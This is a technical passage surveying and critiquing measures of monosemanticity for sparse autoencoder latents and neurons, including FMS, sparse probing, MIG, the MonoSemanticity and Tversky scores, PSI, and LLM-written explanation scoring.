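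The ordinary SAEs' average FMS of 0.27 is hard to interpret without its parts. If no latent carries any information about a concept, the capacity is 0.5, the local part is 0, and the global part is 1 because further latents don't help either, so the FMS is 0.25. The ordinary SAEs were clearly better than that, with capacities around 0.70, but their average FMS was only 0.02 higher. Härle and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is near 0 whenever either part is. This lowered the ordinary SAEs' average to 0.03 and the guided SAEs' from 0.52 to 0.38. Härle and colleagues preferred the arithmetic mean because they see the two parts as complementary, and because the harmonic mean is very sensitive to noise when one part is near 0.

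A low local part also doesn't imply that anything is wrong with the best latent. In the guided SAE for toxicity, the second-best latent fired only on swear words. In the one for style, the third-best fired on words like "shall". Each could be a good latent for a narrower concept, but because swear words predict toxicity, the swear-word latent lowers the toxicity latent's score. Nearly all concepts in real text have clues like these, so most can't reach a local part of 1.

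Härle and colleagues describe a second version of FMS that uses linear classifiers instead of trees, and they call its scores directly comparable to those of the tree version. But the linear version's removal step retrains on all the remaining latents together. If the best latent alone reached 0.75 and the rest combined reached 0.95, the local part would be −0.40. Anyone publishing an FMS therefore needs to state which version they used.

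### Sparse probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a network's activations. Gurnee and colleagues limited the probe to at most $k$ neurons and tracked how its performance changed with $k$. They did this for more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, with $k$ between 1 and 256. Their main measure was F1, which combines purity and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{purity} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{purity} + \text{recall}}$$

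Choosing the $k$ neurons is the difficult step because there are far too many combinations to try. One solution is to rank neurons individually, for example by how much their average activation differs between inputs with and without the concept. Another is to train a probe on many neurons, keep those with the largest weights, and repeat with fewer each time. For small $k$, Gurnee and colleagues could also find a set and prove it was the best.

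A high F1 at $k = 1$ means one neuron is enough. If F1 is low at $k = 1$ and rises steeply as $k$ increases, the concept is spread across several neurons, which can happen in different ways. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that each responded to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers had observed, as one would expect from superposition. A probe for athletes could show the same steep rise because the model has a separate neuron for each sport. Only one of those neurons would fire for each athlete, so checking which neurons fire together distinguishes the two explanations. That check fails for a concept like "living female soccer player", because a model could represent it with separate neurons for living people, women and soccer, which would also fire together.

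The invented unit has an F1 of 0.40. Adding the second latent raises this to 0.61 if it covers snippets the first missed, but leaves it unchanged if it covers the same ones. Sparse probing can therefore miss redundant units, which the local part of FMS does not. If ten neurons all detect French equally well, the probe selects one and the curve is flat. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the chosen neurons and probing again to find redundant ones.

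SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes sparse probing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the sparse probing test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. Accuracy averaged 0.722 with one latent and 0.852 with five, so the best latent usually left out a good part of the concept. With one latent, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. A version of the test with 113 datasets instead of five reduced this threshold to 0.004. The ordinary SAEs' local parts of 0.00 to 0.03 correspond to accuracy differences of at most 0.015, so they are indistinguishable from zero if FMS is as noisy as the smaller test.

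### Mutual information gap and completeness

Researchers who train networks to give each property of an image its own variable faced the same problem earlier. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap (MIG). For concept $k$, let $I_{(1)}$ and $I_{(2)}$ be the highest and second-highest mutual information that any unit has with the concept, and let $H_k$ be the entropy of the concept's labels. Then

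$$\text{MIG}_k = \frac{I_{(1)} - I_{(2)}}{H_k}$$

and the overall score is the average over concepts. Subtracting the second-best unit penalises redundant copies. It also penalises rotation, where two units each contain a mixture of the same two concepts.

The local part of FMS is the same idea with accuracy in place of mutual information, and Härle and colleagues acknowledge the connection. But the two measures can rank different units first. The invented unit has higher balanced accuracy than the second latent (0.667 against 0.65). If we count each unit only as on or off, however, the second latent has higher mutual information (0.106 bits against 0.054), because it fires only on legal snippets, while 600 of the 1,000 snippets that activate the invented unit are not legal. Dividing the difference by the label entropy of 0.469 bits gives a gap of 0.11 in the second latent's favour.

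MIG also falls when the concepts are correlated. In simulations reported in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), it dropped from about 0.8 to 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99, although the units still recovered the concepts equally well. If legal texts were usually formal, a latent for formality would carry information about legal text and reduce the gap for the legal latent. Swear words lower the FMS for toxicity in the same way.

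Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, take all the units into account, not only the best two. They train a predictor for each concept and record how important each unit is to it. If $q_{ij}$ is unit $i$'s share of the total importance for concept $j$, and there are $D$ units, the completeness of the concept is

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{D} q_{ij} \log_D q_{ij}$$

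Completeness is 1 if only one unit contributes to predicting the concept and 0 if all $D$ units contribute equally. A second score, disentanglement, applies the same formula to the shares of one unit's importance across concepts. It is therefore close to the label entropy of the previous section, while completeness uses the entropy over units for a given concept. In a test with computer-generated images of a teapot, two networks had nearly equal disentanglement, 0.90 and 0.91, but completeness of 0.76 and 0.87. The choice of predictor mattered more than the difference between the networks. The first network's disentanglement fell from 0.90 with a random forest to 0.66 with a linear predictor.

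Completeness is hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes because the base of its logarithm is the number of units. A concept spread equally over ten units has a completeness of 0 in a layer of ten units, but 0.77 in a dictionary of 24,576. The effective number of units, calculated like the effective number of concepts, is 10 in both cases and easier to understand.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied both scores to SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using sentences generated with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most latents were informative about only one of the four concepts, so disentanglement was high, but each concept was spread over many latents, so completeness was low. Probe performance generally stopped improving at about ten latents. Testing only four concepts can easily make a latent look more selective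 than it is, but this does not explain the low completeness.

### Feature splitting and absorption

One reason SAEs spread a concept over several latents is feature splitting, in which a larger SAE has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in *A is for Absorption* when they tested whether SAE latents detect the first letter of a token. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L". They count a split when an extra latent raises the F1 of a sparse probe by more than 0.03.

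Feature absorption leaves a broad latent with exceptions. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect tokens that start with "s", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was only about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but the "short" latent's activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. The top examples of latent 6510 would not reveal this gap.

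The cause is the penalty that keeps SAEs sparse. Suppose that the features "starts with S" and "short" have directions of length 1 at right angles. To represent the word "short", which has both features, an SAE with one latent for each needs both latents at activation 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" latent instead points along the sum of the two directions, the "starts with S" latent can stay off, and a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ gives the same reconstruction at a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model where one feature was present in 25% of inputs and another in 5%, always alongside the first. The latent for the broad feature learned to fire only when the narrow one was absent, so it missed a fifth of its concept even though its purity was perfect.

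The next table shows how the scores react in simple cases. Apart from the latents described, the dictionary contains no information about the concept.

| Latents for the concept | Purity of the best | Recall of the best | Local | Global | FMS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One perfect detector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two identical perfect detectors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two latents that cover half each | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
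| One latent, with a fifth absorbed by another | 1 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Purity is 1 in every row. Splitting a concept evenly lowers FMS to 0.28, barely above the 0.25 for a concept that the dictionary does not represent. Splitting needn't be a defect, though. Chanin and colleagues note that separate latents for "l" and "L" are easy to find and may be more useful than a single one. Scoring the narrower concepts as well would reveal this, since each latent could score well on its own letter. Härle and colleagues similarly suggest dividing toxicity into concepts such as hate speech and profanity. Absorption is worse because it leaves a latent that matches a concept like "starts with S, except for 'short'", which no sensible vocabulary includes.

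Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. First-letter latents also tended to have high purity and low recall in sparser SAEs, and low purity and high recall in denser ones. Judging SAEs by purity alone would therefore favour those whose latents miss the most instances of the concept.

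Their absorption rate is calculated over the tokens that a full linear probe classifies correctly. It is the share of these tokens on which all the main latents for the letter are inactive and a single other latent clearly supplies the information. This misses cases in which several latents supply the information together or the main latent still fires weakly. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a graded version, the share of the concept's direction that comes from absorbing latents instead of the main ones. It reports 1 minus this share, so higher is better. Härle and colleagues report that guidance raised an "absorption fraction" from 0.34 to 0.61 for toxicity and from 0.06 to 0.41 for privacy. They mark higher values as better, but if those numbers are the raw share, guidance made absorption much worse.

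### A score for concepts, not for units

A more basic limitation of FMS is that a unit with two meanings can score very well. Suppose a latent fires on every legal and cooking snippet in the invented dataset and on nothing else, and no other latent carries information about either concept. Its purity is 0.50 for both. Its balanced accuracy for legal text is 0.94, because cooking accounts for only a ninth of the non-legal snippets. The local part is 0.89, the global part is 1, and FMS is 0.89. Cooking gets the same score, so averaging over concepts doesn't reveal the problem. If the comparison texts contained no cooking snippets, the FMS for legal text would be 1.

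This can easily happen with real data. Härle and colleagues compared Shakespeare's lines with modern versions of the same lines, so a latent that also fired on Korean or computer code would not have scored lower. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for scientific paper titles, but titles made up less than half of its activations in raw counts. Most of the other activations were on section headings. MIG has the same weakness. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that MIG can become large when one variable absorbs the information about every concept, and leaves such cases out of its experiments.

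FMS can be defended because it measures something purity cannot. Someone who wants to detect toxicity with one latent has little use for a pure latent that catches a tenth of the cases, and it helps them to know whether the other nine tenths are in one other latent or in 40. To check separately for some extra meanings, Härle and colleagues plotted the guided privacy latents' average activations on all 24 types of private information and on ordinary words. The latents responded weakly to related types, such as first and last names, and did not respond to the ordinary words.

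With 26 concepts, FMS examines at most 26 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents, the best one for each concept, so it cannot show how monosemantic the dictionary is as a whole. To catch most of the selected latents that have several meanings, one could also count how often the same latent ranks first for more than one concept, and compute each latent's purity on a broad sample of text chosen without regard to the concept.

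## Similarity among the inputs that activate a unit

Purity, label entropy and FMS all require a list of concepts in advance. Another family of scores needs no labels and instead measures how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another. If a latent fires only on photos of koalas, a good image model will rate the photos as similar, whether or not "koala" is on anyone's list. Intruder detection, in which a judge looks for the odd one out, uses the same idea. These scores still depend on how someone chooses to define similarity.

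### The MonoSemanticity score

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score (MS) for units in image models. The score uses a large set of images and a separate encoder, an image model that turns each image into a list of numbers (an embedding).

1. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Write $\tilde{a}_n$ for the rescaled activation on image $n$.
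2. For each pair of images, compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of their embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. Average these similarities, weighting each pair by the product of the unit's two activations.

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

A pair of images gets full weight only if the unit activates strongly on both, so the score needs no activation threshold. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on each of two koala photos, 2 on a car photo and 0 on a beach photo. The two koala photos have a similarity of 0.9, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1.

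| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Koala and koala | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| First koala and car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Second koala and car | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Beach and anything else (three pairs) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.4 | | 0.94 |

MS is $0.94/1.4 \approx 0.67$.

The formula in the 2025 preprint of the same paper is almost certainly a misprint, and the NeurIPS version has the one to implement. The preprint's formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights, which would give $0.94/6 \approx 0.16$ here. Adding six more photos on which the unit is off would lower the result to 0.02, although the unit's behavior would be the same. A sparse latent could never score well, because if it fires on 1% of the images, only about one pair in 10,000 has any weight. Yet the preprint reports scores of up to 1.00, the same scores as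 the NeurIPS version, whose formula divides by the sum of the weights. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) also states the score as a weighted average.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also found a way to compute MS without going through every pair. If $\mathbf{h}_n$ is the embedding of image $n$ scaled to length 1, three running sums are enough:

$$u = \sum_n \tilde{a}_n, \qquad v = \sum_n \tilde{a}_n^2, \qquad \mathbf{w} = \sum_n \tilde{a}_n \mathbf{h}_n, \qquad \text{MS} = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2 - v}{u^2 - v}$$

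Expanding $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ counts every pair of images twice and each image paired with itself once, and subtracting $v$ removes the self-pairs. For 65,536 images, this method cut the computation from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

MS is closely related to purity. If an encoder gave a similarity of 1 to any two inputs with the same label and 0 to all other pairs, MS would be the chance that two inputs, drawn in proportion to the unit's activation, share a label. For the invented unit this chance is about 0.36, if each "other" snippet is treated as having its own label. A real encoder gives degrees of similarity instead, so a latent for several breeds of dog is penalized less for mixing breeds than it would be under breed labels.

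Like label entropy, the monosemanticity score (MS) can penalise a latent with one broad meaning, such as all birds or a visual style. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, whose latents come in nested groups, on photos of plants and animals. The first group, with three latents, had an average MS of 0.06, and the last and largest group had 0.24. The first latents tend to be broad because they have to reconstruct the input on their own.

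Pach and colleagues leave the extension to text for future work. The choice of encoder would matter at least as much there. With a text encoder that groups passages by topic, a latent for closing brackets would score low.

### Agreement with human judgement

Pach and colleagues checked MS against human judgement by putting 1,000 questions to 71 people on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit next to the 16 for another, and asked which set's images looked more alike and more focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority answer was used.

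People agreed with MS 82.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose from 56.6% for units whose scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% for those that differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The preprint's main text has lower figures, 79.0% overall and a rise from 55.7% to 93.5%, but the detailed table in its appendix fits the later ones.)

The overall figure gives equal weight to small and large differences, and large ones are uncommon. In one of the study's SAEs, MS averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two random latents would typically differ by about 0.2. Around that difference, people agreed with MS only 66% to 71% of the time. MS is therefore good at separating very coherent units from very incoherent ones, but a difference of 0.1 between two latents means little.

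The study also couldn't test how MS treats weak activations, because people saw only the top 16 images.

### Very low and very high scores

The original neurons in CLIP had very low scores. In the last layer, their average MS was 0.0135, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Hundreds of neurons are unlikely to be almost equally polysemantic, so the rescaling step is a better explanation. These neurons have both negative and positive activations, so setting the lowest activation to 0 puts a typical image somewhere in the middle of the range and gives it substantial weight. MS is then close to the average similarity between any two images in the dataset, whatever the neuron responds to.

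In the four-image example, adding a fifth image with an activation of −10 and a similarity of 0.1 to the others lowers MS from 0.67 to 0.33, although the unit responds to koalas as strongly as before. In a dataset of 50,000 images, there would be so many ordinary images that the koalas would barely affect the score. The gap between CLIP's neurons and its SAE latents is therefore poor evidence that the neurons' strong activations are incoherent. It would be fairer to set activations below a high quantile to zero before scoring a dense neuron.

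Every SAE with 64 times as many latents as its layer had neurons contained at least one latent with an MS of 1.00. For CLIP's last layer, such an SAE has 49,152 latents, of which about 22 are active per image. The average latent fires on about 23 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, so many must fire on fewer. If a latent fires on just two images, its MS is the similarity of that one pair, so two nearly identical photos are enough for a perfect score. A 1.00 is much more likely to come from such a pair than from a large set of different photos, since the koala close-ups that Pach and colleagues use to illustrate a high score reached 0.9. A latent that fires on only one image has no pairs, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues give it a 0.

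The lowest scores have the same cause. Because $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$ can't be negative, the average similarity of $n$ equally weighted images can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$. The worst latent in one of these wide SAEs scored −0.12, which is possible only if fewer than ten images account for all or nearly all of its activation. The ratio $u^2/v$ gives an effective number of images for any unit (2.4 in the koala example) and is worth reporting next to MS.

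The highest MS in a dictionary is a bad way to compare dictionaries, because a wider SAE has more chances to produce a high-scoring latent by luck. For the Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, the highest score rose from 0.89 to 1.00 but the average fell from 0.23 to 0.13 as the number of latents grew from 4 to 64 times the number of neurons.

Averages are also biased in favour of sparse codes. The average was 0.37 with one active latent per image and 0.07 with 50. But the SAE with one active latent explained only 31% of the variance in the model's activations, compared with 75% for the SAE with 50. An SAE with one active latent per image does little more than sort images into groups, and it is easy to make such groups coherent.

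### Dependence on the encoder

MS depends on the outside encoder, even when the unit and the images stay the same. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, an image model trained without captions. When they used a version of CLIP instead, average MS rose from 0.01 to 0.48 for CLIP's original neurons and from 0.23 to 0.62 for one SAE.

The cause is that in some models all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated images have a high similarity. Filus and Pokuciński measured a mean cosine similarity between images of 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for the image-and-text model BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2. MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

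Rescaling the score removes much of this difference. If $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity of random pairs, then $(\text{MS} - \bar{s})/(1 - \bar{s})$ is 0 for a unit that fires at random and 1 for a perfectly coherent one. Using the average MS of the original neurons as an estimate of $\bar{s}$, the SAE's scores of 0.23 and 0.62 become 0.22 and 0.27. This puts both encoders on the same scale, but they can still differ in which images they represent as similar. Shuffling a latent's activations among the images would give the same baseline and also show how far a rarely active latent's score can deviate from it by chance.

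The choice of encoder seems to matter less for ranking units. In the human study, MS agreed with people about equally often whether the encoder was DINOv2 or CLIP.

### The Tversky score

Filus and Pokuciński's own score, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), avoids the outside encoder. It describes each image by the set of latents that are active on it, where "active" means above the latent's mean activation on the training data. Write $B_n$ for this set. The similarity of two images is the intersection over union (IoU) of their sets:

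$$J(n, m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

$J$ is a special case of a similarity formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky. A latent's TMS is the average of $J$ over at most 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and branches, the images share three of the five latents, so $J = 0.6$. Filus and Pokuciński expect a latent for bird wings to score well because its images tend to share beaks and feathers too.

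That reasoning is also the main weakness of TMS, because different concepts can occur together. A latent that fires on both surfboards and wetsuits would score well if its images also share latents for waves, sand and sky. A latent for the colour red would score badly if it fires on cars, apples and flags, although it has only one meaning. Filus and Pokuciński recommend guarding against misleading co-occurrence by checking the variance of the image embeddings within the activating set. This check reintroduces an encoder, and the surfboard and wetsuit images might well pass it.

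TMS also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If a concept is split among several latents that always fire together, each adds to the overlap and raises the scores of the others. The number of active latents per image matters as well. Any two images in a latent's activating set share at least that latent. If they share no others and each has ten active latents, $J$ is $1/19 \approx 0.05$, but with 64 active latents it is $1/127 \approx 0.01$. This effect may explain part of the advantage that Filus and Pokuciński found for sparser SAEs.

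Filus and Pokuciński compared TMS with MS on SAEs for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, using each model as its own encoder for MS. The rank correlation between the two scores across latents ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the SAE. It exceeded 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 SAEs but varied more for CLIP, which they attribute to CLIP's anisotropy. Anisotropy can't be the whole explanation, because for one type of CLIP SAE the correlation was between 0.22 and 0.35 with ten active latents but between 0.87 and 0.90 with 64, and the encoder was CLIP both times. Also, if anisotropy only raised all similarities by the same amount, it wouldn't change the ranking of the latents.

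Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the two scores predict the effect of deleting latents. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 image classes from an SAE's latents, set the latents with the largest weights for a class to zero, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The table shows the correlation between this drop and an SAE's average score, across 18 SAEs per model.

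| Model | Mean similarity of images | TMS, one latent deleted | MS, one latent deleted | TMS, four deleted | MS, four deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DINOv3 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| BLIP2 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 |

TMS did better for CLIP, and MS did slightly better for the other two. With 16 or more latents deleted, neither score had a significant correlation for CLIP. The 18 SAEs differed in how many latents were active per image, and those with few active latents tended to have higher scores and to lose more accuracy when a single latent was deleted. Sparsity alone could therefore explain much of the high correlations. Comparing SAEs of equal sparsity would be necessary to rule this out.

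### Clusters among the activating inputs

An average similarity can't distinguish one loose group from two tight ones. If a unit fires equally on koalas and cars, with similarities of 0.9 within each group and 0.1 between them, its MS is about 0.5. A unit whose images all have pairwise similarities of 0.5 gets the same score, though it may well represent one broad concept. An average also hides a rare second meaning. If a unit has 50 inputs of one kind for every input of another, only about 4% of the pairs contain both kinds. Clustering the inputs addresses both problems.

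Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, clusters inputs by the reason the neuron fired. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products. Foote keeps the products separate, as a list:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{h} \odot \mathbf{w}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is what the neuron receives, $\mathbf{w}$ is its list of weights, and $\odot$ means multiplying position by position. Suppose the weights are (1, 1, 0), and two inputs arrive as (3, 0, 5) and (0, 3, 5). Both produce a sum of 3, but the products are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which are at right angles, so the neuron fired for two different reasons. The shared 5 makes no difference because the neuron ignores it.

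Foote applied this to the language model GPT-2 small. For each neuron, he collected up to 100 texts that produced at least 75% of its maximum activation, then merged them into clusters by the cosine distance between the products of the neuron's inputs and the weights. The median distance was 0.21 within clusters and 0.73 between them, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 when he clustered the inputs without multiplying by the weights. One neuron's main behaviour had almost 50 times as many examples as its second, so a person reading a few top examples would probably have missed the second.

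The number of clusters, or the average distance between examples, can then serve as a measure of polysemanticity without labels or an outside encoder. But both can only detect a mixture that arises at the neuron itself. If a neuron gets its only input from a polysemantic neuron in the layer before, all its products lie along one axis and the distance between them is 0, however unrelated the inputs are. Two clusters can also reflect different evidence for one concept, such as a dog's face and its legs. The distances also depend on the coordinate system, because rotating $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{w}$ together changes the individual products but leaves every activation unchanged.

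*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses the same products to split units in image models. Its clustering algorithm chooses the number of clusters and leaves out ambiguous inputs. Each cluster becomes a subunit, which receives the weights that matter most for its cluster and an equal share of those that no cluster dominates. For example, if a unit has weights (1, 1, 1), and the first input is important for dogs, the second for oceans and the third for both, the subunits get (1, 0, ½) and (0, 1, ½). These add up to the original weights, so the subunits sum to exactly the original unit's value before its activation function.

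DUNE changes units rather than scoring them, but it makes the clusters easier to test. Splitting a unit should give each subunit a higher MS than the original if the unit had two meanings, but should raise MS little if the clusters were arbitrary. Bağcı and colleagues report that their subunits match or exceed the monosemanticity of those from other methods on several image models, without changing the model's outputs.

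### The Polysemanticity Index and its null baseline

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, combine clustering with labels. Their Polysemanticity Index (PSI) is high for a unit whose inputs form several distinct groups that people can name. They take the 50 image patches that activate a unit most strongly, embed them with CLIP, and divide them into two to five clusters. PSI has three components:

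- $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the images' class labels.
- $D$ measures how clearly one text description fits each cluster better than the next best description.

Gupta and Kumar compare each component with a null baseline and convert the difference, in standard deviations, to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. PSI is the product of the three numbers, so a unit at chance level on all of them gets $0.5^3 = 0.125$. A low PSI doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic, because a unit that fires on a mixture of inputs with no clear structure would also score low.

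The baseline for $S$ has a more serious problem. $S$ is the silhouette score. For each patch, it compares the average distance $a$ to the other patches in its cluster with the average distance $b$ to those in the nearest other cluster:

$$\frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.9, the silhouette score is 0.89. To create the null baseline, Gupta and Kumar apply the same random rotation to all of a unit's embeddings and compute the score again. A rotation preserves every distance, so $a$, $b$ and the score do not change. The baseline therefore equals the real value for every unit, apart from small differences caused by the random starting points of the clustering, and the calibrated component should be about 0.5 whether the clusters are excellent or absent.

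Gupta and Kumar report the opposite. In the later of the two parts of the network they tested, this component alone separated real units from the null perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 (the chance that a random real unit scores higher than a random null one). They attribute this to the rotations destroying the geometric structure, but their description of the method notes that rotations preserve distances, so the procedure as described can't have produced the published result. Perhaps the code rotated each embedding separately, which would scatter the patches in all directions. That baseline would be far too easy to beat, since almost any set of natural images, including the patches of a unit that fires only on dog faces, has more structure than random points. A useful baseline would have the same overall spread as the real embeddings but only one cluster.

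PSI is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 produced a ranking of units that had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original. Switching text encoders gave a correlation of about 0.21 for $D$. The paper also has two values for PSI's overall AUROC in the later part of the network, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in the table. The first is probably a typo, since the second fits the rest of the paper. PSI may still be useful for finding candidates to inspect by eye, but its scores for individual units are not reliable.

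### Training on the score

Once MS was fast to compute, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues could use it in training. They add a term called MonoLoss, which is 1 minus the units' average MS over a batch of images, to the usual training objective. For one SAE on CLIP, the average MS rose from 0.361 to 0.514, and the variance explained fell by less than one percentage point. For an SAE on a vision transformer (ViT) trained with class labels, MS rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but its reconstruction worsened more than the CLIP SAE's.

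After training on MS, purity for ImageNet classes was higher in all 12 combinations of encoder and SAE type. The largest increase was from 0.152 to 0.723, for the SAE on the ViT, and the smallest was negligible. A higher MS proves little after training on MS, but purity uses human labels and not embeddings, so its increase is decent evidence that the latents became more specific.

But purity also rises if latents fire less often. The ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class, so a latent can reach a purity of 0.723 only if it fires on at most 69 images. The published averages don't show how much of the increase came from rarer firing. Reporting recall or the number of activating images per latent would show this.

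Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found direct evidence that a network can exploit MS. When they applied MonoLoss to the existing final layer of an image classifier, the model overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so they had to add a new layer and apply the loss there. In one comparison of units at the same rank, the unit trained without MonoLoss fired on 2,837 images and the one trained with it fired on 73. Training with MonoLoss did not harm the classifiers, whose ImageNet accuracy improved by up to 0.6 percentage points.

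Foote tried something similar with neuron embeddings, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Adding the distance between embeddings to an SAE's training loss lowered the average distance from 0.21 to 0.08. Here the latents fired more often, on a median of 32 test images instead of 7, so rarity can't explain the improvement. But replacing the network's activations with the SAE's reconstruction now lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. A latent can also bring its distances to zero without becoming more monosemantic, by reading from a single neuron, whatever that neuron represents.

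A better test of MS is to change the training in a way that doesn't use it. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, did this with SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each image. One of their methods penalises the activations that fall outside the top $k$, which encourages latents to be either clearly on or near zero. It raised the average MS in all 18 settings and class purity in all nine where they measured it, with almost no effect on reconstruction. For the ViT with 32 active latents, MS on ImageNet rose from 0.346 to 0.474 and purity from 0.244 to 0.384. (The test isn't completely independent, because they chose the strength of the penalty by its effect on MS in separate validation data.)

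The two measures agreed much less about which image model had the best latents. Without the penalty, and again with 32 active latents, the SAE on the ViT had the lowest MS of the three that Jacquier and colleagues tested. It scored 0.346, compared with 0.498 for CLIP and 0.586 for SigLIP2, another image-and-text model. But it had the highest activation-weighted purity, at 0.417, compared with 0.290 for CLIP and 0.358 for SigLIP2.

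## Agreement with automatically written explanations

A written description can replace both the list of concepts and the measure of similarity. If a unit responds only to legal text, a reader given the description "legal text" should be able to predict where the unit fires. Language models can write and test such descriptions for millions of units, and most evaluations of SAE interpretability now rely on this method. But an explanation score measures how well a description predicts a unit's activations, not how many meanings the unit has.

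### Writing and testing a description

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a procedure with three steps:

1. Run a model and its SAE on a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, 40 short texts that activate the latent, with the active tokens highlighted, and ask for a brief description.
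3. Give the description to a second language model, the judge, which uses it to predict the latent's activations on other texts.

The texts in step 3 should be new to the explainer. However, Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' software uses the same random seed to draw the explainer's examples and the test examples, so the explainer had already seen 10 of each latent's 50 test examples.

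The oldest way to score the predictions is simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions and then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of the test texts. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted one, the score is their correlation over all tokens:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

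A score of 1 means the predictions match the activations perfectly apart from scale, and 0 means they are unrelated. Each neuron's test set had only ten texts, five containing the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*).

Simulation is expensive because the judge has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues replaced it with two kinds of yes-or-no question. In detection, the judge reads whole texts and decides which ones activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the judge decides whether they fit the description. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the estimated cost for 100,000 latents was $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation. All three scores agreed moderately with human ratings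 of the descriptions, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

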